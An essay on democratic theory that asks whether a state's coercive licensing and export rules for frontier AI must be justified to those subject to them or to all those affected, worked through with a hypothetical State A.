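# To whom must coercive AI regulation be justified: those subject to it or all those affected?

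## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, through laws that carry penalties. A state may fine a company that trains a model without permission, or prosecute one that sells advanced chips to a prohibited buyer. Only a few countries host the companies these laws target, so a rule made in one of them regularly affects people who had no vote on it: users abroad who lose a service, foreign firms that have to change how they work, and whole populations who would be harmed if a dangerous model escaped control. Here, "the regulating state" means the state (or the European Union) that makes and enforces such a rule, and "outsiders" means people who have no vote there, wherever they live.

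When a state restricts frontier AI in this way, to whom does it owe a justification? Democratic theorists disagree. Some hold that a state must justify a rule to everyone subject to it (the all-subjected principle), others that it must justify the rule to everyone whose interests it affects (the all-affected principle), and others that a state answers to its own citizens first. They developed these answers for other subjects, chiefly immigration, voting rights and cross-border pollution. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argued that whether a democracy may close its borders on its own authority depends on who is entitled to a justification for closing them. Most of the terms of his argument also apply to export licences, though some fit less well.

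A state can regulate AI at four points: training, deployment, remote access and the supply of chips. Training is the computation that turns data into a working model. For the most advanced models, it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which makes it hard to hide and possible to license. Deployment is the release of a finished model to users, and a state can require a company to test the model first or hold it back. Remote access means using a model over the internet while it runs on machines the company controls, so a state with power over the company can order it to refuse some users. Very few firms design and make the most advanced chips, and a state that hosts such a firm can forbid exports or attach conditions to them.

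### The licence example

Suppose State A, a democracy, is home to several frontier laboratories and to a company whose chips run data centres all over the world. A's parliament passes a law in two parts. The first forbids anyone to train a model using more than a set amount of computation, the compute limit, without a licence. The second forbids laboratories to serve a model to foreigners, wherever they live, without a separate licence to serve that model to them, so a model can be on sale to A's citizens and closed to everyone else. Anyone who breaks either part faces heavy fines, or prison in the worst cases.

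The compute limit also has effects outside A's territory. A foreign laboratory may sell a model in A only if it trained the model within the limit or under A's licence. A's chip company may sell only to data centres that agree to observe the limit.

At least seven groups have a stake in this law: A's laboratories, A's citizens, foreigners who live in A, foreign laboratories that sell into A, foreign data centres that use A's chips, foreign users who lose access to a model, and foreign publics who would bear part of the harm if a model licensed by A proved dangerous. Which groups are subject to the law and which are only affected by it depends a good deal on how those terms are defined.

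### Coercion, subjection and being affected

Coercion means making people comply by force or by the threat of a penalty. This definition is narrower than some everyday uses, which include peer pressure and advertising, but it is close to the older philosophical usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, which surveys writers from Aquinas to the present, treats the enforcement of law through force or punishment as one of the clearest cases. Few of those writers think coercion is always wrong, since no society seems able to do without it. But it limits freedom, and most people think that whoever uses it needs a good reason.

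The most influential modern analysis of coercion is Robert Nozick's, from 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, one party coerces another only if it aims to keep the other from doing something, tells the other that doing it will bring a consequence that makes the act less attractive, and gets the other to believe this. The other must then refrain, partly to avoid the consequence. A's law fits this analysis well enough when a laboratory drops an unlicensed training run for fear of the fine. But on Nozick's conditions A does not coerce a laboratory that never wanted to train a large model, since the fine is not why it refrains, or a laboratory that trains anyway and pays the fine, since it does not refrain at all.

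Democratic theorists usually want a wider notion of coercion, because they ask about a standing relation between a state and a person, not whether a particular threat worked. Abizadeh supplies one that covers both acts and threats. A coercive act removes an option directly, as when officials enter a data centre and switch the machines off. In a coercive threat, the state announces a future action that it expects to keep people from choosing an option they might otherwise choose. Neither definition depends on what the person wanted, so both of the awkward laboratories are subject to a coercive threat.

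Subjection is harder to define. A person is subject to a rule when a state exercises it over them, but theorists have at least three accounts of what that involves. Dietrich (2023), in *Who are the people?*, sets out the two best known. Abizadeh defines subjection as exposure to coercion. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman defines it as having a legal duty, so a person is subject to a law when the law claims authority over what that person does. The two accounts disagree about a would-be migrant. Guards and fences keep her out, so she is subject to the border regime on Abizadeh's account. Beckman replies that a state claims authority only over people on its territory, and she is outside it, so she has no duty under its laws and no right to help make them.

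Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes a fuller kind of subjection. People ordinarily live under many enforceable laws, which together shape their lives by opening and protecting some options and closing others. On this third account, being subject means living under an authority. It handles tourists better than the other two accounts do, since a weekend visitor has legal duties and faces penalties like anyone else, yet hardly anyone thinks she should vote. In Dietrich's view, however, the requirement of lasting subjection looks ad hoc. If coercion is what calls for a say, one coercive law should be enough.

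A decision affects people when it bears on their interests, making their lives go better or worse in some respect, whether or not anyone gives them an order. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) uses two examples to show why "affected" needs a qualifier. The school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use is their business if it destroys the ozone layer. He therefore speaks of people who are "relevantly affected", and suggests that relevance depends on which of their interests are at stake. He also notes that Danes have no legal duties under the Swedish rules for maintaining nuclear plants just across the water from Copenhagen, yet few people would infer that those rules do not concern them.

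It is an open question how much a person must have at stake to count as affected. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes a range from any interest a decision might touch to only those interests that are fundamental or bear on justice. Under A's ban on serving foreigners, a hospital abroad that had built its diagnostic work around a model would fall at a quite different point on that range from someone who used the model to plan holidays.

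### The boundary problem

The demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision, and the boundary problem is how to decide who belongs to it. The obvious democratic method is a vote, but a vote cannot be held until someone has decided who can vote. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the problem, and Frederick Whelan named it in 1983.

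Suppose A puts its licence law to a referendum and must decide whether foreign users can vote. It could hold an earlier referendum on that question, but somebody would then have to decide who votes in the earlier one, and so on without end. The problem also arises in real disputes. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* uses the example of Northern Ireland, which Whelan had also discussed. A committed democrat could ask for a vote there alone, across the United Kingdom, or in the Irish Republic as well, and each choice favours one side in advance.

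Whelan concluded that democracy, as a method by which groups decide, cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group itself" (quoted in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). Dahl reached much the same conclusion. One way to accept it is to let every people define itself, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed in 1942. A's citizens would then be the demos because they say so. Dahl objected, as Song recounts, that this view implies that Britain was already a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and that excluding Black southerners did not make the American South undemocratic.

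A theorist may try to avoid the first circle by defining the demos, without a vote, as everyone subject to the law or everyone affected by it, but this leads to a second circle. Dietrich objects that the laws in question come from a demos that already exists, so the test assumes what it was meant to settle. In the licence example, A's law determines who belongs to the body that should have approved it. Foreign users have a complaint against the law only because A's existing parliament wrote the second part as it did. If parliament had enacted only the compute limit, those users would have kept their access and the list of people with a claim would have been different.

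How much damage this does is disputed. Carmen Pavel, whom Dietrich discusses, thinks that democrats must accept some historical accident in how a people first forms, but can still press for everyone under its laws to have a say afterwards. Dietrich counters with the example of a colonial power that refuses a colony independence but gives everyone who lives there a vote. Everyone subject to the laws can then help make them, but the colonised still have a justified complaint.

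Other writers argue that the original circularity can be avoided. Song argues that Whelan is right only if democracy is just a procedure. If it also rests on values such as equality, those values can help to determine who belongs without a prior vote. Arrhenius separates democracy as a method of decision from democracy as an ideal, for instance an ideal about the fair distribution of power, and expects the ideal to settle who belongs. These replies seem to stop the regress in principle, but they do not by themselves determine who the members are, since people who value equality may still disagree about whom to treat as equals in which decision.

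Miller thinks the problem has usually been framed too narrowly. Besides the constituency (who takes part), someone must set the domain (where and to whom the decision applies) and the scope (which matters the body may decide at all). An outsider who objects to A's law might therefore mean that she should have had a vote, which is a request to join the demos. She might instead mean, without asking to join, that A should not make rules that reach her or that no single state should settle this matter.

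### Two senses of "justified to"

The word "justification" is also ambiguous, and writers on every side blur its two senses. Abizadeh distinguishes them clearly. On the approach he calls liberal, a state must be able to justify its power to each person as free and equal. This requirement concerns the content of the reasons, which must take account of that person's interests and standing, and it leaves open who took part in the discussion. On the approach he calls democratic, the people over whom a state exercises power must have the opportunity to take part in the political process, on terms that fit their freedom and equality. The first approach is justification by reasons, and the second is justification by participation. A rule is justified to people by reasons when it rests on reasons they could accept, whether or not they helped make it.

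Abizadeh points out that an enlightened autocrat could pass the first test and fail the second. So could A. Its licensing office might publish a long and honest account of why a given model is too dangerous to serve abroad, and answer foreign users' objections, but still give those users no part in the decision. If A instead gave outsiders ten seats in a parliament of five hundred, and the other members always outvoted them without replying, the outsiders would have participated in a sense. Abizadeh would not accept this, because his second condition rules out an entrenched majority that imposes its will without offering reasons. Participation as he understands it includes an exchange of reasons, though good reasons can exist without participation.

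Sliding between the two senses causes trouble when support for a claim in one sense is taken as support for it in the other. Many people would grant that A owes foreign users some account of why it cut them off, but this is far from showing that A owes them a vote. Miller illustrates the difference with a selection committee, which must consider every candidate's interests fairly but should not include any of the candidates. He allows that some interests call for consultation, and that a narrower set may justify a place in the deciding body. Fung and Gray, by contrast, group many forms of influence together, including votes, speeches to a council, protest marches, union representation, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect others. That legal duty requires no action from the affected people, so it is much closer to justification by reasons, even though it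 is on the same scale as voting. Someone who rejects the all-affected principle because it would give half the planet a vote may have no objection to this version of it.

### Who is subject to A's law, and who is affected by it

With these terms in hand, the seven groups sort as follows.

| Group | Subject to the law? | Affected by it? |
|---|---|---|
| A's laboratories | Plainly | Plainly |
| A's citizens | Plainly, and they have a vote | Plainly |
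| Foreign residents of A | Plainly, without a vote | Plainly |
| Foreign laboratories selling into A | Disputed: they could leave A's market | Plainly |
| Foreign data centres using A's chips | Disputed: they could buy other chips, if any are good enough | Plainly |
| Foreign users who lose access | Disputed: A closes an option to them but gives them no order | Plainly, though the loss may be large or trivial |
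| Foreign publics exposed to the risks | Disputed: A gives them no order and makes no threat | Plainly if harm comes; disputed while it is only a risk |

Very few of A's citizens will ever train a large model, so for most of them, being subject to the licence law means living under A's general authority and having a duty they will never be tempted to break. Foreign residents live under the same authority and lose access under the second part of the law, but cannot vote on either part. An emigrant who left A thirty years ago may still be able to vote on both. Song observes that both principles count against using citizenship as the test, because it excludes long-term residents and includes some expatriates whom the state's decisions barely affect.

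The dispute about foreign laboratories and data centres is over choice. A attaches real duties and penalties to doing business on its terms, but a firm can in theory refuse the business. For foreign users, the dispute is over whom A threatens, because A threatens the laboratory, which then blocks the user's account, and she can no longer do something she could do before. Foreign publics are a stranger case because the danger to them comes from a licence that A grants. A permission to train does not instruct them to do anything, yet it may expose them to more harm than any of A's prohibitions would.

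## The case for justifying coercion to those subject to it

Most democrats believe that a state may not force its own citizens to live under laws they had no part in making. Abizadeh argues that anyone who believes this must say the same about foreigners whenever the state coerces them as well. He makes the argument about border control, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. People are autonomous: they can set aims of their own and direct their own lives.
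2. Coercion always invades autonomy.
3. So a state must justify its coercive power democratically to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
4. A state that controls its border exercises coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens.
5. So a state may not settle its border law alone, unless foreigners have had a say in leaving the matter to it.

In the third step, "justify" means to justify through the participation of those subject to the coercion. Someone who accepts only that coercion requires good reasons can conclude only that border law must take proper account of foreigners' interests. Abizadeh argues that committed democrats cannot limit democratic justification to people inside the border, and he does not try to persuade people who reject democracy.

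### What coercion does to autonomy

Abizadeh takes his idea of autonomy from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz thinks autonomous people control their own lives to some degree and pursue projects they have chosen. He thinks this requires the mental capacity to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, which means not being subjected to another person's will through coercion or manipulation.

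Coercion sometimes damages the first two conditions. Years of solitary confinement may wreck a prisoner's capacity to plan, but most laws don't have that effect. Coercion also removes options, but a person can lose some and still have plenty. An engineer whom A forbids to train a very large model can do many other worthwhile things with his skills. On Abizadeh's view he has still lost some independence, because A has put its will in place of his. Abizadeh gives the example of a contented slave whose master leaves him a good range of options. The slave has no wish to leave, but he would be beaten if he tried. Nearly everyone thinks something is badly wrong with his position, and a shortage of options cannot explain what it is.

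So whether someone is owed a justification does not depend on how much they lose. If a landslide had destroyed the engineer's data centre, he might have lost more than A took from him, but nobody would owe him a justification.

Abizadeh can answer the objection that a motorist who stops at a red light for fear of a fine seems to have little in common with a slave. He claims only that coercion needs a justification, so he can admit that the law invades the motorist's independence only slightly, and traffic law is easy to justify. People cannot secure their own autonomy without common institutions backed by force, so a state can often defend its coercion by pointing to what those institutions do for the people it coerces. That defence is harder to use abroad. A's citizens get courts, roads and police in return for obeying A's laws, but a foreign user who loses access to a model gets none of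 these, so A would have to show that the restriction protects her too.

Abizadeh bases his test for a coercive threat largely on Nozick's conditions, but drops the requirement that the person refrain from acting because of the threat. The state must still tell her what it will do if she acts, and she must believe that it can and will do it. If the threatened consequence involves physical force against her, Abizadeh thinks nothing more is needed. A Zambian with no plans to visit the United States is therefore subject to American border coercion, just like a Mexican whom guards turn back.

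A reader of Abizadeh's article worried that this would make everyone subject to nearly all of every country's laws. Nigeria threatens to punish gay sex in Nigeria, so in theory even an American who never goes there could incur the penalty. Abizadeh replies that Nigeria does not address this threat to people outside the country. States do address border laws to outsiders, by the nature of those laws, and they also address to outsiders the few laws that purport to govern conduct abroad, such as the American Helms–Burton Act of 1996, which threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba.

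This test gives different results for different parts of A's compute rule. The ban on unlicensed training inside A resembles the Nigerian law. The ban on selling a foreign model in A unless its maker kept to the limit looks more like a border law, since A addresses it to companies outside and sets the terms on which they may enter. If the comparison holds, the people who run a foreign laboratory are subject to A's threat even if they never meant to sell there. Two things could weaken the comparison. For most breaches A threatens a fine, which is not itself physical force, although a state will eventually use force against someone who refuses to pay. And a company with no staff or property in A may not believe that A can punish it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, raises a related doubt about his fourth step and gives examples of the limits to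 what states can do to foreigners.

The case for counting foreign users as coerced is weaker. A threatens the laboratory, not the users, so A can coerce them only through a coercive act. Abizadeh counts physical force against a person's body and barriers to her movement as coercive acts, but leaves open whether other ways of removing an option also count. Miller distinguishes coercion from prevention, which closes one option while leaving others open, and would probably call a blocked account prevention.

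### Why Abizadeh's demos has no fixed boundary

A defender of closed borders may object that the third step extends justification to too many people, because democracy is rule by a particular people and a state owes democratic justification only to them. Abizadeh thinks this view makes democratic theory contradict itself. If power is legitimate only when it matches the people's will, then the power to decide who the people are must also match their will, and Whelan's regress shows that this is impossible.

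He also raises what he calls the externality problem. Drawing a line between members and non-members exercises power over both groups, but it denies non-members a vote. A state cannot claim to justify its power to everyone subject to it while treating membership as a matter for members alone.

He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a people that exists before politics and has a will for the state to carry out. On his view, democratic legitimacy depends on people justifying power to one another, and it extends to everyone subject to that power. This is what he means by calling the demos "in principle unbounded". A may not refuse someone a say merely because she is not a member, but it need not give everyone on earth a vote on its parking rules, since it does not coerce everyone on earth through them. He treats the unbounded demos as a standard for criticising actual states, not as a global people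 that already exists. He compares it to the standard that allowed democrats to demand votes for women in countries that already considered themselves democratic.

A's government might reply that its people have a right of self-determination, which covers rules for a dangerous technology. Abizadeh answers that appealing to self-determination assumes we know which group is the "self", which is the point in dispute. He then asks why the world should have separate states at all and examines five common reasons. He finds that four of them count against a unilateral right to close borders. For example, separate states may guard against a world tyranny, but they offer a refuge from tyrants only if people can get in. The fifth reason, protecting a minority that outsiders would otherwise dominate, can support such a right, but only in special circumstances.

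At least one of these five reasons, subsidiarity, does not apply neatly to AI. Subsidiarity assigns each matter to the smallest political unit that can control it effectively. A hosts the laboratories and the chip company, so it can control training without help, which seems to favour leaving the decision to A. But A is too small to control the harm from a dangerous model, which can spread beyond its territory.

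Abizadeh concludes that citizens and foreigners could control a border jointly, or that foreigners could agree, through institutions in which they have a real say, to leave control to the state. This is more modest than requiring a world referendum. In A's case, outsiders might consent to A's running the licensing office, but A cannot rely on its own good behaviour instead. Abizadeh rejects the reply that a state may keep the right to close its border so long as it does not use that right, because foreigners would then owe their freedom to the "goodness of citizens' hearts".

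Abizadeh also allows people to have more or less of a say. He accepts that citizens generally have more at stake than foreigners, with exceptions such as migrants who risk drowning to cross from Morocco to Spain. Foreigners for whom the option of entry has little value would have the weakest rights of participation. Those for whom it is valuable would have more of a say, those who need it for an adequate range of options more still, and citizens perhaps the most. On the same scale, the hospital that relies on a model for diagnosis would have a stronger claim against A's ban than the holiday planner. Abizadeh denies that this is the all-affected principle under another name, because a person must be subject to coercion before she has any claim at all, and her interests only determine how much of a say she has.

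### Rawls and Forst on the duty to give reasons

John Rawls and Rainer Forst also support a duty to people subject to power, and both begin with the reasons a state can offer. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that citizens exercise political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Political power is coercive, and people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life, so a majority cannot justify force to a dissenter with reasons she could accept only by converting. A could defend its compute limit with evidence that very large models are dangerous, which people of any faith can examine, but not on the ground that thinking machines offend God.

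Rawls addressed this principle to the citizens of a single society, which he treated as closed, so that people enter it by birth and leave it by death. The principle therefore does not address foreign users. One can extend it to them by keeping his reason for it, that force against free and equal persons needs a defence they can accept, and dropping the limit to citizens. Rawls did not do this himself. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which deals with international affairs, he had whole peoples give reasons to each other. On that model, A might owe an explanation to another country's government but nothing directly to the users who live there.

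Forst's principle has no such limit. In *The Right to Justification*, he argues that every human being has a basic moral right to ask for reasons for the norms others subject her to. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege she denies to others or assumes that they share her values. They must also be general, so that nobody's objections are ignored. Suppose A says that it cuts off foreigners to keep its own people safe. This reason is reciprocal only if A would accept it from a foreign state that cut off the supply of a component A's hospitals depended on.

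Forst thinks people need the standing to demand and contest their rulers' reasons. Without it, they are still at their rulers' mercy, even if those rulers volunteer good reasons. This view is close to Abizadeh's. But Forst's test of generality covers everyone affected by a norm, so supporters of the all-affected principle can also appeal to him.

### Three accounts of subjection, three different groups

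Any duty to justify a law to those subject to it depends on who counts as subject, and each of the three accounts of subjection picks out a different group in the licence example. If being subject means being coerced, the group includes everyone in A, including tourists, and probably the foreign laboratories that sell there. It may also include foreign users, depending on what counts as a coercive act. If being subject means having a legal duty, foreign users are excluded, because A places the duty on the laboratory that serves them. A foreign laboratory is included to the extent that A's law imposes duties on its sales. A foreign data centre is a borderline case, because its duty to observe the limit comes from an agreement with the chip company. If being subject means living under an authority over time, the group includes only citizens living in A and settled foreign residents, so A would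 owe nobody abroad a say.

Even within one account, a good deal depends on how one reads the law. Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius make this point in a working paper, *Giving Those Subject to the Law a Vote*, which appears in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022). They compare three ways of reading a conditional law:

- Narrow scope: for every person x, if x meets the condition, then x has the duty.
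- Wide scope: every person x has a duty, and what it requires is conditional (do this if you meet the condition).
- Mixed scope: for every person x, if x is within the state's jurisdiction, then x has a conditional duty of this kind.

A requires anyone who trains a very large model there to have a licence. On the narrow reading, only the people who train such models are subject to the rule, so only they should vote on it, which would let the laboratories regulate themselves. On the wide reading, everyone on earth is subject to it, since everyone has a duty to get a licence if they train such a model in A. The mixed reading includes everyone in A and nobody else. It comes closest to how states actually allot votes, but the working paper in Bowman's volume objects that it gets this result by assuming that jurisdiction should be narrow, which supporters of the principle needed to show.

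Goodin and Arrhenius illustrate the point with a law against pollution. The narrow reading would give a vote to the polluters but not to the people who drink the water. The mixed reading gives those people a vote, but for the wrong reason: they might someday pollute. A's compute limit raises the same problem. Most of A's citizens care about it because a dangerous model could hurt them, yet the mixed reading gives them a vote because they might conceivably train one. People just across A's border face the same danger but have no vote. Some decisions, such as going to war or leaving a treaty, may need no new law, although people are certainly "subject to" them in the sense of being exposed to the consequences.

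In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius look for the most credible account of what it means to be subject to the law and conclude that even this account has serious problems. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it in any case. Being subject to a law would then be one way, perhaps an especially important one, of being affected by it.

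How damaging this is depends on why someone held the principle. In the working paper, Goodin and Arrhenius compare the principle with existing voting practice because many of its supporters recommend it as the realistic option, one that would not give half the world a vote. The result is embarrassing for those supporters but much less of a problem for Abizadeh. He thinks existing practice is illegitimate, so he would expect a mismatch. He also says that he leaves the all-affected principle aside because he does not need it, not because he rejects it.

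Another version of the view keeps coercion as the test but specifies when it matters. In *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Miglino (2021) notes that some theorists think only frequent and pervasive coercion entitles people to a say, while others, like Abizadeh, think a single law can be enough. He proposes asking how far the coercion limits a person's ability to plan her life, which depends on what the law prevents her from doing, how many such laws she faces and how long they last. He argues that a law must restrict her options significantly and for long enough, but that one such law can be enough. A speed limit binds a motorist for years but barely affects her plans. A smoking ban punishable by ten years in prison is harsh, but it restricts a tourist only during her visit.

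On these tests, a would-be migrant has a claim against a single border law, because where people can live matters a great deal to their plans. A foreign researcher who has built her career around one of A's models would have a claim against the ban on serving foreigners, if A coerces her at all, while a casual user would not. These tests require somebody to judge which parts of life matter. Miglino would leave this partly to research on what people value. Goodin and Arrhenius similarly notice that when they ask what would make someone "significantly" subject to a body of law, they end up asking how much the law affects her.

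### Tourists, children and emigrants

Philosophers often test the all-subjected principle by asking whether it gives votes to the right people. Tourists are the standard difficulty. Andrić argues in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (2020) that this doesn't count against the principle, because every plausible theory has trouble with tourists. Democracy is self-government, he says, and a state does govern its visitors, if only briefly. He thinks tourists have some claim to a vote, but that other considerations outweigh it.

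Children are a harder case for this view. The working paper in Bowman's volume uses the example of a seventeen-year-old American who must register for the military draft when he turns eighteen. He will become subject to the law within the year without doing anything, yet he may have no vote on it. A sixteen-year-old in A who could be penalized for running a forbidden training job on rented machines has no vote either. Robert Dahl limited the principle to adults. That may be sensible, but the limit must rest on something other than subjection, presumably competence. Abizadeh can accommodate children a little more easily, since he leaves open whether people can participate through representatives, and someone else could represent a child.

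The principle would also deny the vote to emigrants who are no longer subject to their old country's laws. Many countries let such people vote, but this may be a reason to doubt the practice rather than the principle. Goodin and Arrhenius point to apartheid South Africa, where only people who were not black could vote on laws that applied solely to black South Africans. If that was wrong partly because the voters did not have to obey those laws, the same objection applies, less strongly, to letting emigrants vote.

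Andrić's own objection uses an invented case. Bureaucracia has detailed traffic laws. To avoid writing its own, Lazyland passes a law making Bureaucracia's traffic law valid in Lazyland. Bureaucracia then considers a new speed limit, and the Lazylanders would like to vote against it. Under the legal-duty account, they should have a vote because the limit will bind them. Andrić thinks this is plainly wrong, because Bureaucracia is only governing itself and the Lazylanders chose to copy it. The coercion account avoids this result as long as Lazyland's own police enforce the rules. He therefore changes the case so that, by agreement, Bureaucracian officers patrol Lazyland's highways and hand out fines. Under the coercion account, the Lazylanders should now have a vote too.

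Something similar could happen with A's compute limit if a small state with few experts made it law at home and invited A's inspectors in. A supporter of the principle might say that such a state has authorised A to legislate for it, so its people have already had their say. Andrić answers that copying a law does not give anyone a mandate. Lazyland's copying law gives the Bureaucracians no duties towards Lazyland, which cannot call them to account.

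The example seems to show that subjection is not always enough, and that it matters how people came under a rule. It weakens outsiders' claims less in the licence example, because foreign users never voted to adopt A's ban and their parliaments cannot repeal it.

Andrić also defends the legal-duty account against Goodin's 2016 objection that laws with worldwide reach would give the whole world a vote. He accepts the implication but denies that it is a fault, because a state that governs foreigners without their participation falls short of democracy and can avoid doing so by not making such laws. If A does not want to give foreign laboratories a say, it can confine its rules to training inside A. The all-affected principle, at least in Goodin's version, does not give A this option, since A would affect people abroad even by leaving the laboratories alone.

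*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues for a stricter limit, that coercion requires democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. The tourist meets neither condition, while people born in A who have always lived there clearly meet both. But a foreigner who chose to move to A and has lived there for forty years might not meet the first, and it would be strange if that choice allowed A to tax and imprison her for the rest of her life without giving her a vote. One could reply that staying is hardly voluntary once her work and family are in A, but then a foreign laboratory that has built its business on A's market could make a similar argument.

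This limit may not exclude foreign users. They did not choose A's ban, and it has no end date, so the remaining question is whether A coerces them. Abizadeh would object to the limit itself, because he thinks even brief coercion invades a person's independence.

### Does coercion earn a vote?

The philosopher Ben Saunders denies that being subject to coercion entitles anyone to democratic justification. He also argues that democratic principles give no practical guidance unless they are combined with other values, such as rights. An example shows why someone might think so. A woman locks her front door and has the police remove a man who climbs in through the window. The police coerce him on her behalf, but she need not give him a vote on whether to lock the door, because her right to her home settles the matter.

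Abizadeh could reply that the woman relies on property law, and that the man should have a say in that law because he lives under it. The case would then show that people may use force under a common law without a new vote each time, but not settle whether a state may make the law without him. Saunders's point about rights is harder to answer, because some claims do seem to come before any vote. To defend its ban this way, A would need such a right. A laboratory may have a right to choose its customers, as the woman may choose her guests, but the ban does not rest on that right, since it overrides laboratories that want to sell abroad. A would have to appeal instead to a right to protect people from harm. That is plausible for a model that could help a stranger make a weapon, but much less so for one that A wants to keep to itself for commercial advantage.

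Uwe Steinhoff argues that even if border control lacks democratic legitimacy, this has no moral relevance, because calling an act democratically illegitimate does not imply, or even suggest, that it is wrong or violates anyone's rights. This objection clearly has some force. The police in a dictatorship may stop a murder, although the murderer never had a vote. And if an unlicensed training run in A carried a serious risk of mass death, A would not be wrong to switch off the machines merely because some of the engineers were foreigners without representation in its parliament.

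But the dictator's subjects still have a complaint about how their country makes its laws, and the law against murder does not resolve it. Andrić takes a similar middle position on laws with worldwide reach, arguing that other ideals may justify such a law all things considered, but that it is still a loss for democracy. Steinhoff rejects counter-arguments from Abizadeh and Maxime Lepoutre, but his claim that illegitimacy does not even suggest a wrong is hard to reconcile with what most people think about states that refused women the vote, whose laws were often good. Abizadeh's practical demand is compatible with Steinhoff's hard cases. He asks democracies to support institutions that give foreigners a say over borders, and he leaves the form of those institutions to trial and error. A could enforce its compute limit today and still have to work towards giving outsiders a say in the next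 one.

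## The case for justifying decisions to everyone affected

If a country licenses a dangerous model, the model could harm people abroad who are not subject to that country's law on either the coercion account or the legal-duty account. Supporters of the all-affected principle think these accounts must be incomplete, since people mostly want a say in a decision because of what it may do to their lives.

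Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), argues that theorists who adopt the all-subjected principle get a tidier but less relevant answer. Even powerful states no longer control everything that matters to their citizens' self-government, so a theory about how states command people leaves out much of what democrats now have reason to worry about. He adds that the principle is purely defensive. It explains why people need protection from illegitimate power, but not why they would want to govern together.

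### From a Roman maxim to Dahl and Habermas

Fung and Gray trace the principle to the Code of Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, which contains the maxim that what touches all alike must be approved by all. In the Code, this was a rule of private law about guardians who shared responsibility for a ward. Lawyers and churchmen later applied it to public affairs, and Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to parliament. The word "alike" refers to the guardians having the same kind of stake. Most modern versions drop that word, and much of the difficulty with the principle arises when the same decision affects people very differently.

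The modern version comes from Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970), which proposes that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and he saw it behind slogans such as "No taxation without representation". But he soon raised doubts about it. People in one city might have the same stake in its schools but quite different stakes in its zoning, so the city might need a different electorate for each question. People who pay more tax might deserve more of a say. And a Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because American politics affected them so profoundly. Dahl found this suggestion troubling, but Fung and Gray think some of these apparent absurdities may turn out to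 be merits. Today, someone whose country's hospitals run on A's models could make the friend's argument seriously.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1996), Jürgen Habermas argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. This is closer to justification by reasons than Dahl's version is, since it depends on what people could accept, although Habermas thinks that in practice one has to talk to people to find that out. He narrows the test for law, where a statute is legitimate if it could win the assent of the citizens who live under it in a properly organised legislative process. Habermas therefore doesn't fully support either defenders or critics of A's ban on serving foreigners. Foreign users' possible objections count if A defends the ban as morally right, but its legitimacy as a statute depends on whether A's citizens could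 assent to it.

### Goodin's argument for a very large demos

Dahl and Habermas both leave it unclear how anyone would draw up the list of affected people. Robert Goodin took up this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what the decision turns out to be.
2. What it turns out to be depends on who makes it.
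3. So nobody can list the people actually affected until the decision is over, when it is too late to give them a vote.
4. The demos must therefore include everyone whom the decision might affect, whichever option wins.
5. Which options come up at all depends on who sets the agenda, so the demos must also include everyone who might be affected by any option that could come up.
6. Almost everyone in the world might be affected by something that some state could decide.

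Suppose A's parliament considers giving foreign hospitals free use of a diagnostic model. If it votes yes, the hospitals' patients are affected and should have had a say. If it votes no, nothing changes for them, and on the "actually affected" reading they had no claim to take part. Their right to vote would therefore depend on the result of the vote. This resembles Dietrich's complaint that a law cannot determine who should have approved it. Goodin keeps the principle but makes the demos large enough that the result no longer changes who is entitled to vote. As Fung and Gray put his conclusion, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

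Many readers have treated this conclusion as a refutation of the principle. It also makes the principle useless for deciding who belongs to which demos, which is what most theorists wanted it for. If nearly everyone belongs to every demos, being affected cannot distinguish A's electorate from its neighbour's.

The most natural objection is to the fifth step. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) proposes that the demos include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take, rather than counting every possible consequence of every possible decision. On this version, A's foreign users have a claim before anyone drafts the ban, because A could lawfully pass one and enforce it through the laboratories. A small state with no laboratories and no chip company would owe them nothing, whatever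 its parliament proposed. This version avoids the circularity because authority and capacity exist before any particular vote. But it may not make A's demos much smaller, since A could foreseeably affect anyone who uses a frontier model and anyone whom such a model could harm.

Warren objects to a different step in the argument. He says the conclusion looks absurd only if we assume that everyone affected, however slightly, has an equal entitlement, and that the entitlement must be a vote. If people who are trivially affected get nothing, and those who are seriously affected can get a hearing, a right to sue or representation by an advocacy group, the result is complicated but possible.

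Goodin offered a fallback, since a global electorate is unlikely to be set up soon. If a state will not give outsiders a vote, it can reduce the number of outsiders who need one by accepting limits on what it may do to them. Where it affects them anyway, it should compensate them. In Miller's terms, this changes the scope of what the state may decide instead of its constituency.

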